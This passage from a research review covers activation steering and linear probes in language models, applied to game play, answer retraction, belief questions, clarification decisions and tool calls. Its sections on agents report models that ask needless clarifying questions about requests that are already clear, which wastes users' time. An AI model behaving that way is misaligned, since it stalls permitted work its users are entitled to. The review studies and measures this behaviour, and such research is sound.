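Sobotka and colleagues used belief steering to test whether the decoded belief influences the action, not to improve play. They steered the three models from their payoff analysis (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b). They used the probe's weights as the steering vector, multiplied them by 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20, and kept the factor that worked best on 50 separate trials. They added the vector in one layer, chosen because the probe decoded well there (layer 10 of 80 for the opponent's strategy in Llama).

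The edits targeted a different belief in each of three games. In the repeated matrix games, where both players choose A or B, the researchers steered the model's belief about how often the opponent plays each action. In a version of Kuhn poker, three players each receive one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The edit pushed the model towards believing that an opponent held a higher card. The Chameleon is a word game in which every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and the group then votes on who the chameleon is. The edit pushed the model's belief about the secret word towards a different word.

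To judge an edit, the researchers compared the steered model's play with its unsteered play in a game where the target belief was actually true. They measured the difference with the total variation distance between the two sets of action probabilities, p and q:

distance = ½ × the sum over all actions a of |p(a) − q(a)|

With two actions, this distance is the difference in the probability of A. Suppose the unsteered model plays A with probability 0.30, and would play it with probability 0.80 if the opponent really followed the target strategy. An edit that raises the probability to 0.35 reduces the distance from 0.50 to 0.45, so it counts as a success, just like an edit that raises the probability to 0.80. The success rate therefore measures how often steering moves play in the right direction, but not how far. An edit with no systematic effect would succeed about half the time.

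In the matrix games, steering succeeded in around 70% of 300 trials. In poker, steering gpt-oss-20b succeeded about 50% of the time, which is the chance level, and steering in The Chameleon was also at chance. The poker test is demanding because an opponent who really holds a better card also bets differently. The edit changes only the model's belief about the card, so it may not reproduce the model's response to those bets.

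The failure in The Chameleon is weak evidence about beliefs because the steering vector was poor. The secret words differ between games and have no natural order, so the researchers did not train a probe for them. Instead, they compared the hidden state with the model's own embeddings of the candidate words (the vectors it uses to represent them) and steered with the same embeddings. This comparison identified the secret word less accurately than asking the model did. In the study's other four belief tests, the trained probes were more accurate than the model's own answers. Steering along a direction that decodes a belief badly may not change the belief at all.

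Even a perfect edit would have given the belief only its normal influence on the action, leaving the belief-action gap as wide as before. The edit aims to reproduce how the model plays when the belief is true, and that play is often far from the best response. If a model plays A only 60% of the time against an opponent who makes A the better choice, a perfect edit would make it play A 60% of the time.

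### Stating the belief in the prompt

Sobotka and colleagues also wrote the decoded belief into the prompt, which avoids the need to find the right direction, layer and strength for an edit. This changed the models' action probabilities a lot compared with play from the original prompt, but payoffs did not consistently improve in any of the games. The tests used 2,000 trials each for the matrix games and poker, and 300 for The Chameleon.

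In about 95% of the matrix games, the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's actual choice. The models responded to the stated belief but often failed to make a better choice. At least part of the problem therefore seems to be combining a belief with the payoffs, which a more precise belief vector would not fix.

Stating the belief partly corrected the bias towards the letter A. When B was the best response, the models gave B a higher probability than without the stated belief. Total payoffs did not reliably rise, so worse choices elsewhere presumably offset this gain.

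GPT-5.4 mini has little of the gap left in games with two actions. It still has a letter bias, but towards B. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, showed little of this bias. The researchers read Sonnet 4.6's reasoning and report that it writes out its estimate of the opponent's strategy before choosing, which in effect puts the belief into its own prompt. They could not steer any of these closed models.

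### Belief edits with larger effects

Belief steering has a much stronger effect on whether a model takes back an answer. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They collected wrong answers that the model could refute itself. For example, a model asked for a politician born in New York City might name Hillary Clinton, but give a different birthplace when asked separately where she was born. Yang and Jia then gave the model the question followed by its wrong answer and let it continue writing. It took the answer back in only 1.5% to 26% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions.

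Yang and Jia trained linear probes to separate true from false answers to unrelated quiz questions, then applied them to the model's answers. The probes were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, but much better at predicting whether the model would retract an answer. So when the model let a wrong answer stand, its hidden state usually represented that answer as correct. This suggests that the model was acting on a mistaken belief rather than failing to act on available information.

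The steering vector was the difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong quiz answers. The researchers added or subtracted it at the last token of the model's answer, in nine neighbouring layers for Llama 3.1 8B. All three models retracted more than 70% of their answers when steered towards "wrong" and almost none when steered towards "right".

However, the edit did not distinguish between correct and wrong answers. Llama often ended its reply immediately after the name, so one version of the test added the word "is" to make it continue. The table shows how often Llama then retracted correct and wrong answers. The figures for correct answers are calculated from the reported precision and recall, given that half of the 1,202 test answers were wrong.

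| Llama 3.1 8B, with "is" added | Wrong answers retracted | Correct answers retracted |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 57% | 12% |
| Steered towards "wrong" | 97% | 96% |
| Steered towards "right" | 32% | 0.5% |

Steering towards "wrong" repaired another 40% of the wrong answers but damaged another 84% of the correct ones. Using the same probe to decide when to steer would not help much, because the probe has trouble telling wrong answers from correct ones. The edit is more useful when someone already knows where the error is. In a set of maths problems, Yang and Jia steered Llama at the token where it had made a mistake, and it went on to reach the correct final answer in 20% of those cases.

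They also traced how the edit affected the rest of the reply. In a language model, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Attention weights determine how much a head takes from each token, and value vectors determine what it takes. Copying only the value vectors from a steered run into an unsteered one made Llama retract 98% of the wrong answers in the test above. Copying the attention weights of the most affected heads led it to retract 59%, barely more than without steering. The edit therefore worked mainly by changing what later tokens received from the answer. The value vectors accounted for less of the effect on a second set of questions, which named a parent and asked for their celebrity child. Copying them led to the retraction of 56% of wrong answers, compared with 82% under full steering.

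In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) also report that editing a model's beliefs changes its actions, but they measure success differently. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions with two competing answers. In one example, the prompt stated that George Auriol worked in London, when he actually worked in Paris, and then asked where he worked. The model reasoned in text before giving a final answer.

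To strengthen the answer that the model had not chosen, the researchers looked for a hidden state in its reasoning that carried this answer. They inserted hidden states into a separate prompt, which asked the model to describe something, and checked whether the description named the answer. They then added a suitable state h_answer to the reasoning at regular intervals and rescaled the result to its original length:

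h′ = (h + αh_answer) × |h| / |h + αh_answer|

An edit counted as a success if it moved the difference between the two answers' logits, averaged over five runs, in the intended direction, even if the final answer did not change. Success rates ranged from 66.7% to 85.4% across models, tasks and directions, where chance would be 50%. The result of about 70% in the matrix games falls within this range. The two results are therefore closer than their descriptions suggest, although Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues present theirs as evidence that beliefs drive the choice of action and Sobotka and colleagues call theirs a weak influence. The inserted state also represents the answer itself, so adding a representation of London may directly raise the probability of the word "London" without changing any belief about where Auriol worked.

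Editing improves accuracy most clearly on questions about what other people believe. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) used short stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker replaces it with almond milk, and Noor sees this in only one of the story's two versions. The model must choose the correct description of her belief. The researchers computed a steering vector from the average difference between correct and incorrect answers, and added it at every token after the prompt.

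They then applied the same vector to two related tasks: predicting what the character will do and inferring a belief from what the character does. The table shows how often Llama 2 models with 13 billion parameters answered both versions of a story correctly.

| Task | Base model, before → after | Chat model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the character's belief | 35% → 66% | 47% → 91% |
| Predict the character's action | 37% → 55% | 38% → 54% |
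| Infer the belief from the action | 33% → 59% | 31% → 87% |

The edits improved answers on both versions of the stories, whereas a vector that merely favoured one type of answer would have improved one version at the expense of the other. These edits therefore come closer to repair than those in the retraction study. But the 7-billion-parameter models gained only 2 to 10 percentage points on the belief questions. The vector may also carry something more general than belief, such as a tendency towards correct answers in this format. The actions are also those of characters in a story, so these results do not show that the model itself would act differently.

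### Why the results differ

Belief edits seem to work best when the model needs little computation to get from the belief to the action. For example, a model that represents its answer as wrong only has to say so, and in the factual questions the belief and the answer are the same word. The 13-billion-parameter models gained 31 and 44 points on inferring a character's belief, but only 18 and 16 on predicting the character's action, which takes a further step.

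In a matrix game, the model has to combine its belief about the opponent with payoffs that change from game to game. In the earlier example, A earns 6 points against A and 2 against B, while B earns 3 and 5, so A is the better choice whenever the opponent plays A more than half the time. Swapping the two rows of payoffs makes B the better choice under the same belief. A fixed push towards A would therefore be wrong in half of these games, whereas an edit to the belief could in principle work in all of them. But the edit works only if the model compares the two choices correctly, and the experiment with stated beliefs suggests that these models often don't.

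The choice of direction may also explain part of the difference. Probe weights are trained for decoding, though they also worked well as steering vectors in the Othello network. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, instead trained small sets of directions to control the model's answer. Their prompts described, for example, a cup that Anna believes is blue but is really red. The model then had to give either Anna's belief or the real colour.

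In three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, patching along directions trained on beliefs moved the answer about reality 87% to 95% of the way to the patched colour. The models therefore seem to store the believed colour and the real one in the same format, without marking the first as a belief. A separate signal at the question's tokens determines which one the model reports. Patching this signal changed the reported colour, and a patch trained on questions about belief had little effect on questions about reality. If beliefs about opponents work similarly, an edit to a stored belief will have no effect when the model uses a different value to choose its action. This is only a possible explanation so far, because Steele and colleagues studied short questions, not games.

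The number of edited layers also differs. Nanda and colleagues edited every layer of the Othello network, Yang and Jia edited between 9 and 23 layers, depending on the model, and Sobotka and colleagues edited only one. In the matrix games, the full history of the opponent's moves stays in the prompt, so later layers can estimate the strategy again from it. Li and colleagues saw this kind of correction even in their small network. Repeating the matrix-game edit over several layers would show how much of its weakness comes from this correction.

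The most important difference may be whether the model was acting on its belief before the edit. The Othello network predicted moves that were legal on the board it represented, and the models in the retraction study mostly stood by answers they represented as correct. Changing the belief changed the behaviour in both cases, but there was already little gap between belief and action. In the matrix games, the decoded belief was usually accurate enough to support a better action, but the model did not take it. Editing a belief that is already accurate cannot make the model compare it with the payoffs. Belief edits are therefore better suited to correcting wrong beliefs, which requires knowing which beliefs are wrong.

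## Editing the decision to ask or to act

When an agent's belief is already accurate, researchers can edit its decision instead. Zavattari and colleagues tried editing both the belief and the decision in agents that ask needless questions. For example, a user might tell such an agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means even though the workspace holds only one addressed to Sam. The agent usually does the right thing once the user answers, so the question mainly wastes the user's time.

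### Identical instructions, different workspaces

Each scenario shows the agent a one-line instruction, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a workspace with three items. The agent must reply in one line, either with "ACTION:" and an item's label or with "ASK:" and a question. The scenarios come in pairs with identical instructions. Only one item fits the instruction in one workspace, while more than one fits in the other, so whether the agent should ask depends only on the workspace.

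A fixed rule with access to the intended item stands in for a human supervisor and marks questions about clear requests as errors. An independent annotator judged 60 episodes and agreed closely with the rule (kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The researchers first planned to study a different failure, in which agents asked a question, received the answer and then asked again. Three models did this in 45% to 67% of episodes. When the researchers changed the harness to show the agent its own earlier question, the failure disappeared in both models they retested. Those agents had repeated their questions because they couldn't see the earlier ones, so the models had no internal fault to repair.

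The method requires models that, when given a clear request, sometimes ask and sometimes act, because the probes are based on comparing the two. Only five of 13 model families qualified. According to the paper's appendix, three of the eight rejected families always asked, two almost never did, and three could not keep to the reply format, though the main text divides the eight slightly differently. The results therefore apply only to models with mixed behaviour.

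Four of the five families asked needless questions about 84% to 90% of clear requests. Newer and larger models do this much less, but they still do it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports rates of 2.6% to 17.3% across 11 tool-using models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest. *Ask, Relax, or Act* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave models 4,320 tasks, and the right choice in half of them was to act. GPT-6 Astra chose wrongly on 303 of the tasks in that half (about 14%), out of 321 errors overall. Claude Sonnet 5 chose wrongly on 468 of them (about 22%), out of 551 errors overall.

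### Two probes at the last prompt token

Zavattari and colleagues trained two linear probes for each layer on the hidden state at the last prompt token, just before the model starts its reply. The belief probe predicts whether the request is ambiguous and is trained on both workspaces of each pair. The behaviour probe predicts whether the model will ask or act and is trained only on clear requests. Because none of those requests are ambiguous, the behaviour probe cannot learn to predict behaviour just by detecting ambiguity.

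In the middle and later layers, the behaviour probe separated the two outcomes almost perfectly in all five families. However, the models always chose their most likely next token, so the prompt fully determined the reply, and the probe may simply have picked up features of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-3B, a classifier given only such features, including the prompt's words and the position of the right item, did nearly as well (an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99). The paper's claims are therefore based on the edits.

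### Moving the decision

The decision edit sets the hidden state's coordinate along the behaviour probe's direction, in one layer and at the last prompt token. The milder dose sets this coordinate to a value typical of acting, and the stronger dose pushes it beyond that value. The researchers chose the layer and dose on training episodes, then tested them once on held-out needless questions.

| Model | Clear requests that drew a question | Layer edited | Flipped, milder dose | Flipped, stronger dose | Test cases |
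|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84% | 28 of 36 | 20% | 97% | 74 |
| gemma-2-2b | 90% | 21 of 26 | 12% | 83% | 76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 88–90% | 21 of 32 | 20% | 72% | 79 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 88–90% | 22 of 40 | 16% | 95% | 81 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 36% | 22 of 40 | 75% | 100% | 24 |

Most of these flips seem to fix a mistake, since the agents already had what they needed to act correctly. When allowed to write out its reply, the edited Qwen model acted on the correct item in 95% of cases. In gemma, all 65 flipped replies named the correct item. The edit pushes the model towards acting but carries no information about which item to choose, so the model must have found the item in the workspace.

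The gap between the two doses suggests that the decision depends only partly on this coordinate. In four families, setting it to its usual value for acting flipped at most a fifth of questions to actions, so something else in the hidden state still favoured asking. The stronger dose overcomes this by pushing the coordinate well past that value.

Random directions flipped none of the questions at the layers in the table. These controls cover only the milder dose, so the fair comparison is with the flip rates at that dose, which are 12–20% in four families and 75% in Phi-4.

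### Moving the belief

Zavattari and colleagues also edited the belief probe's coordinate in both directions in Qwen and gemma. Setting it to a value that strongly indicated an unambiguous request removed at most one of 74 needless questions in Qwen and none of 76 in gemma. In cases where the model had acted, setting it to a value that strongly indicated an ambiguous request produced no questions in 13 Qwen cases and one in 12 gemma cases. They conclude that the model correctly represents the request as clear but does not use this information when deciding whether to ask.

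The first of these results is weaker evidence than the number of cases suggests, because Qwen's belief needed little correction. On the belief probe's scale, where negative scores mean "unambiguous", Qwen averaged −2.22 when it asked a needless question and −2.65 when it acted. Pushing the belief further toward "unambiguous" might not change a model's reply even if the model relied heavily on that belief.

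Pushing the belief towards "ambiguous" is a better test, but the models acted on so few clear requests that the test had only 12 or 13 cases. The 95% confidence intervals for the effect extend up to 23% in Qwen and 35% in gemma. The milder decision edit flipped 20% of cases in Qwen and 12% in gemma, so the test could have missed a belief effect of that size.

The edit also changes only the last prompt token, while the descriptions of the items remain available at earlier tokens. There is some evidence that ambiguity affects Qwen's decision. Qwen asked about roughly 93% of ambiguous requests in the later steering tests, compared with 84% of clear requests during data collection. The difference is small, but there should be none if ambiguity had no effect. Information about ambiguity may reach the decision through other tokens, or along a direction that the probe did not find.

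The belief and behaviour directions were nearly perpendicular in every family tested, and other researchers have found the same for decisions about tool use. This fits the idea that the two are separate, but it is weak evidence on its own because random directions are usually nearly perpendicular too.

Two other studies did change behaviour by editing something like a belief, but the directions they used also contained the decision. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) edited one to three numbers in the hidden state of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The edit turned between 11.6% and 52% of direct answers to ambiguous questions into refusals or requests for clarification, and the reverse edit turned a similar share back into answers. They found the direction by comparing ambiguous questions that the model had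 declined to answer with clear questions that it had answered. These groups differ in both the belief and the decision, so the effect could come from either.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steered Gemma 3 27B on multiple-choice questions that it could decline to answer. It declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest steering they tried toward low confidence, and 7.0% when they steered it toward high confidence. They built the steering vector by comparing questions where the chosen answer was far more probable than declining with questions where the two probabilities were closer. The vector therefore reflects how near the model is to declining, as well as how sure it is of its answer. Zavattari and colleagues' behaviour probe avoids this mixture by comparing only clear requests.

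### A model that seems unsure

Phi-4 behaves differently from the other four families. It asked about only 36% of clear requests but at least 97% of ambiguous ones, so ambiguity does affect whether it asks. Its belief scores also varied with its behavior, averaging −12 when it asked a needless question and −41 when it acted. The ratio of the first average to the second is 0.29, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 in the other families.

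Zavattari and colleagues take this to mean that Phi-4 asks because it misreads the request, while the others read it correctly and ask anyway. "Misreads" may be too strong, because even the −12 is on the unambiguous side of the scale. A safer reading is that Phi-4 is less certain when it asks. The researchers have not shown that this uncertainty causes the questions, because they did not run the belief edit in both directions on Phi-4, where it would have been most informative. The pattern also comes from a single family.

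Still, the distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Suppose asking a question carries a penalty of 1 and acting on the wrong item carries a penalty of 10. If an agent estimates a 20% chance of picking the wrong item, acting has an expected penalty of 2, so asking is the better choice given its belief. An agent that asks in this case has a belief-action gap of zero and needs a more accurate reading of the workspace. If the agent estimates only a 2% chance, acting has an expected penalty of 0.2, so asking leaves a gap of 0.8. A better reading would not help much here because the agent's estimate already favors acting.

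### Steering only when the probes disagree

For a mixture of clear and ambiguous requests, Zavattari and colleagues used their gate to apply the decision edit only when the belief probe indicated a clear request and the behaviour probe predicted that the model would ask a question. They tested this on Qwen in three runs of 200 new scenarios, about half of them ambiguous.

| Qwen2.5-3B, errors per 200 scenarios | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
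|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, no steering | 91 | 86 | 95 |
| All errors, gated steering | 24 | 17 | 16 |
| Acting on an ambiguous request, no steering | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Acting on an ambiguous request, gated steering | 11 | 8 | 9 |

Over the three runs, gated steering removed 224 errors on clear requests and added nine on ambiguous ones, about 25 removed for each one added. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the task. A user who would rather answer 30 needless questions than have the agent send out the wrong draft once might prefer the unedited model. The study's main score, which simulates a supervisor with limited attention, counts both kinds of error equally.

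The annotator also judged 60 shuffled episodes without knowing which ones were steered. Steering reduced the need to intervene by 81% based on the annotator's judgments, and by 87% based on the rule for the same episodes.

Telling Qwen not to ask unnecessary questions did not help. The simulated supervisor stepped in 80, 66 and 82 times in the three runs with the instruction, compared with 67, 65 and 72 without it. The second increase is negligible, and the counts depend partly on which episodes the supervisor happens to watch. The result is good evidence that the instruction failed to help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

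It is also only one instruction in one small model. When Li and colleagues spelled out what each type of reply had to contain, the share of matched pairs in which GPT-6 Astra made both decisions correctly rose from 76.7% to 98.3%. Instructions about when to ask seem less reliable. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, a prompt that encouraged questions made agents ask more on fully specified tasks too, and a prompt that discouraged questions often suppressed useful ones.

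Many models instead ask for clarification too rarely. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that most of ten older models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it. When asked to answer the same questions, they requested clarification at most about 5% of the time.

A gate also helps with this problem. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of about 8 billion parameters that answer questions about images. A question such as "What is the man holding?" is ambiguous if the picture shows several men. Prompting was better than steering at getting the models to ask which man the user meant or to give an answer for each, and combining the two worked best. But the combination also produced such replies to 66.3% of the clear questions. The researchers then added a probe to detect ambiguity, and steered the models towards such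 replies when it found ambiguity and away from them otherwise. This cut the rate on clear questions to 17.0%, while the rate on ambiguous ones fell less, from 86.4% to 73.6%. The share of all questions handled appropriately rose from 59.0% to 77.0%.

The probe's accuracy limits how well the gate works. On one of the two datasets, the probe was right 77.2% of the time, and its mistakes accounted for most of the remaining errors. When Riedler and colleagues gave the gate the true labels instead of the probe's predictions, Qwen3-VL's score on that dataset rose from 73.8% to 92.7%.

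Some of the benefit of gated steering comes from moving part of the decision out of the model. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an external rule can achieve without any internal edit. Seven open-weight models could either answer a multiple-choice question themselves or consult an expert and take a score penalty. At the highest penalty, even a correct expert answer scored at most −0.5 points, while a model's own wrong answer scored 0. The models still consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases.

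In a second task with eight models, You et al. kept the answers fixed and used a simple rule to choose between the model's answer and the expert's, based on expected scores. The rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices. A version that used only each model's average accuracy did about as well as one that used the model's confidence on each question. Most of the gain therefore came from taking into account the points each choice could gain or lose.

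In a similar test of Qwen's gate, the harness could force the reply to begin with "ACTION:" whenever the gate opens and let the model fill in the item. Zavattari and colleagues do not report this comparison, so it is unclear how much the internal edit adds to the gate.

### Which direction to push

In gemma, the choice of direction mattered less than the gate. As a control, the researchers built a "question style" direction from the difference between hidden states under instructions to always ask and to never ask. In Qwen, at the milder dose, this direction flipped five of 74 needless questions, compared with 15 for the behaviour direction. In gemma, it flipped all 76, while the behaviour direction flipped nine. With the gate, it reduced the simulated supervisor's workload in gemma by 89%, compared with 63% for the behaviour direction.

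The two directions are nearly perpendicular in Qwen (cosine similarity 0.05 to 0.12) but overlap substantially in gemma (about 0.5). Zavattari and colleagues conclude that the gate makes the edit selective and that the best direction must be found separately for each model. The gemma result is less surprising than the word "style" suggests, because the contrast between being told to ask and being told to act is itself close to the decision.

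They then checked whether a sparse autoencoder could separate the two directions in gemma. Ten of its roughly 16,000 features predicted asking as well as the full probe did. But of the 50 features most closely tied to each direction, 19 were the same, when chance would give fewer than one. The researchers clamped different groups of features in 78 needless questions, using the milder dose:

| Features clamped | Questions flipped |
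|---|---|
| Tied only to the behaviour direction | 0 of 78 |
| Tied only to the style direction | 0 of 78 |
| Tied to both | 4 of 78 |
| The ten best predictors of asking | 7 of 78 |

Only the last result is statistically distinguishable from zero. Flipping seven of 78 decisions is a small effect, but the full behaviour direction flipped only nine of 76 at the same dose, so the ten features may account for much of its effect. They also moved the hidden state further along the style direction than any other group did. Automatically generated labels describe some of the features tied only to behaviour as detecting choices and unclear things, but clamping that group changed no decisions. The features tied to both directions include ones for questions and for the word "ACTION", the two ways a reply can begin.

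## Steering tool calls and checking which action results

Before any tool runs, an agent has to choose whether to call a tool, ask the user for missing details, answer directly, or decline because it has no suitable tool. Suppose an agent can search for flights. If the user asks for flights from Oslo to Rome on Friday, it should search. If the user names only Rome, it should ask where the trip starts. If the user wants a refund, it should decline.

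When an agent has four options, an edit that makes it abandon one wrong action can lead it to another, whereas with two options the only alternative is the right action. Most studies of steering tool calls have nevertheless treated the choice as whether or not to call a tool.

### Agents that call too rarely

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, describe a "lazy agent" failure, in which the hidden state indicates that a request needs a tool but the model doesn't call one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe at layer 18 almost perfectly separated requests that needed a tool from those that did not (AUROC 0.9996), but the model called a tool for only 11% of the requests that needed one. The researchers built the test by filtering public datasets, so the probe may partly detect differences in topic or wording between the two groups.

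Their method makes one edit, at the last prompt token:

1. A router, which is a linear classifier, reads the hidden state h and assigns the request to maths, code, search or translation.
2. A linear probe for that domain estimates the probability p that the request needs a tool.
3. The method mixes two steering vectors, v = v_domain + βv_global. Each is a difference of class means scaled to length 1, computed from one domain or from all four.
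4. A signed gate g is +1 if p is above a threshold τ, −1 if p is below 1 − τ, and 0 in between.
5. The edit is h′ = h + gαv.

With τ = 0.6, for example, the method adds the vector when p is 0.9, subtracts it when p is 0.2 and does nothing when p is 0.5.

On the MTU-Bench test set, steering raised the F1 score from 0.18 to 0.50 and cut the false positive rate from 0.15 to 0.05. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's calls that were needed) and recall (the share of needed calls that the model made). The counts below are calculated from the reported rates.

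| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Needed calls made, of 96 | Unneeded calls made, of 96 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 11 | 14 | 0.18 |
| Full method | 34 | 5 | 0.50 |
| No gate | 35 | 48 | 0.39 |
| Global vector only | 38 | 8 | 0.54 |
| Mismatched domain vector | 41 | 11 | 0.55 |
| Random direction | 10 | 8 | 0.18 |

The gate clearly matters, since without it the model made unneeded calls on half of the requests. The domain vectors are harder to justify. The global vector alone and a mismatched domain vector both gave a higher F1 than the full method, although both led to more unneeded calls. A random direction also reduced unneeded calls from 14 to 8, so part of the reduction may not depend on which direction is used.

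Even with the full method, the model missed 62 of the 96 needed calls. The probe separates the two groups so well that a harness could probably catch most of the missed calls by forcing a call whenever p is high. Wang and colleagues do not report that comparison. Steering also failed in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, which never called a tool with or without steering. In a model with 8 billion parameters, steering raised F1 from 0.38 to 0.64.

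### Needing a tool and calling one

Whether a request needs a tool depends partly on the model, because a small model may fail at a calculation that a larger one gets right. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, had each model answer every question ten times without tools. They counted a tool as necessary for a question if the model got any of the ten answers wrong. The test had 4,000 arithmetic problems, where the tool was a calculator, and 817 factual questions, where it was a search tool.

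Four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were wrong about whether to call a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made 1,526 unnecessary calls and missed 140 necessary ones, while Llama 3.2 3B made 600 unnecessary calls and missed 1,559 necessary ones.

Under this stricter definition, probes could no longer detect the need for a tool almost perfectly. They did fairly well on arithmetic, where long expressions look hard, but much less well on factual questions. Probes for whether the model was about to call a tool worked well on both.

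Cheng and colleagues then compared the directions of these two kinds of probe, which partly aligned in some middle layers but were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last prompt token. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 70B, their cosine similarity was −0.018 for arithmetic and 0.026 for factual questions. As with the ask-or-act probes, this is weak evidence that the need for a tool doesn't affect the decision, because it could do so in the earlier layers, where the directions partly align.

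Steering two 8-billion-parameter models along the calling direction corrected between 66.2% and 100% of their wrong choices. However, the researchers steered only decisions they already knew were wrong, and always towards the right choice, so the test could not show whether steering would also make correct decisions wrong. They did not steer along the need direction, which would have tested whether the represented need influences the call.

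The need probe can also control the action without any internal edit. The researchers forced the token that opens a tool call when the probe indicated a need, and blocked it otherwise. Wrong choices fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions. Because the probe makes the decision, the remaining errors come from the probe. Simply taking the calculator away would have achieved much of Qwen3-8B's improvement. The model needed it for only about 14.5% of the problems, so its wrong choices would have fallen to about that level.

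### Agents that call too often

The six models tested in *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) call tools too often, which is the opposite of the lazy agent's problem. On When2Call, a benchmark that tests when to use a tool, they called one in 92% to 99% of the cases that required it, but refrained in only 2% to 42% of the cases where they should not have called one.

Shi and colleagues attribute this to a constant bias towards calling. They trained a sparse autoencoder for each model and selected the features that were most active before tool calls and those most active before requests for information. The margin m is the average activation of the call features minus that of the other group. They then fitted

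P(call) = σ(βm + β₀)

where σ turns any number into a probability and σ(0) = 0.5. If only the margin mattered, β₀ would be zero, and a model would be equally likely to call or not when the two groups were equally active. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probability of a call at m = 0 was 0.894, and the odds were even only at m = −0.533. To cancel the bias, the researchers added a fixed vector designed to lower every margin by β₀/β, which is 0.533 in this case. The vector weakens the call features and strengthens the others.

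In Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy rose from 37.6% to 54.6% on requests that did not need a tool and fell from 96.5% to 91.7% on requests that did. Overall accuracy rose from 69.9% to 75.0%. It also rose by 0.8 to 3.7 points in Qwen3.5-4B and two Ministral 3 models, but barely changed in Gemma 3 4B and fell by 1.6 points in Gemma 3 1B. Because the edit pushes every request in the same direction, it works much like raising the threshold for calling a tool.

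The evidence for a constant bias is weaker than the evidence that the edit works. Two groups of different features can have equal average activation without supporting the two actions equally, so an offset could come from how the margin is built. The bias kept the same sign in 34 of 36 tests across six autoencoders per model. However, on a second benchmark with 100 examples per model, contrastive activation addition, which does not estimate the bias, did almost as well as the edit (82.75% overall accuracy, against 83.75%).

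### Switching from one tool to another

Steering can also change which tool an agent calls. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged the hidden states at the last prompt token over two or three example requests for each tool. To switch from tool a to tool b, they subtracted a's average from b's and added 0.7 times the difference to the hidden state. They tested all 210 ordered pairs of 15 invented tools in eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Steering in the last layer produced the intended tool name in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the model. Random vectors of the same length did so in at most three pairs.

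In the last layer, steering seems to do little more than raise the score of the first token in the new tool's name. Four of the tools had names starting with "get", such as get_weather and get_news, and steering never switched between them because the model was already going to write "get". In every model, forcing the first token of the new tool's name switched the tool in more pairs than steering did.

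In the three models they examined most closely, Wu and colleagues removed the parts of the steering direction that directly raise the scores of tool names. At least 92% of the tool switches remained when they steered in the middle layers where steering had its largest advantage, but almost none remained when they steered in the last layer. The middle-layer direction therefore influences the choice of tool before the model converts that choice into a word.

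Most target tools in this experiment did not suit the request, so the success rates measure how well steering controlled which tool the agent named, not whether that tool was a good choice. In a separate test on 20 airline tasks, the researchers replaced the tool the agent had chosen with the one its hidden state most resembled. Task success changed by −30 to +5 percentage points across five models, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The researchers found no sign that the tools matched to the hidden states were better than the ones the agents had chosen.

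### When a changed action counts as repair

Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, track which action the agent switches to when an edit changes its decision. Suppose an agent is about to search for flights, and an edit makes it ask for more details instead. If the user left out the departure city, the edit has repaired the decision. If the user wanted something the tool cannot do, the agent should have declined, so the edit has replaced one wrong action with another. If the request was complete, the edit has broken a correct decision. These outcomes change the number of correct decisions by +1, 0 and −1 respectively, so wrong-to-wrong changes don't show up in the total, and repairs can offset broken decisions.

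The experiments used all four actions in When2Call. Each item comes with four ready-made replies, one for each action, and the reply the model scores highest counts as its choice. The model does not write its own reply or run a tool, so the results cover only the choice of action.

Li and Li group errors into channels by the right action and the wrong one the model chose. A linear probe, or "router", flags inputs that seem to belong to a channel. The edit then adds that channel's direction to the output of one layer's feed-forward block at every token. For their three main tests, they found the direction by computing which change would most increase the right action's score relative to the wrong one, then averaging over training errors.

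An error can stay as it was, reach the right action (A) or reach another wrong action (O). A correct decision flagged by the router can stay correct or break (B). For a channel with N errors:

target-hit rate = A / (A + O)

target gain = (A − O) / N

damage rate = B / (number of correct decisions flagged)

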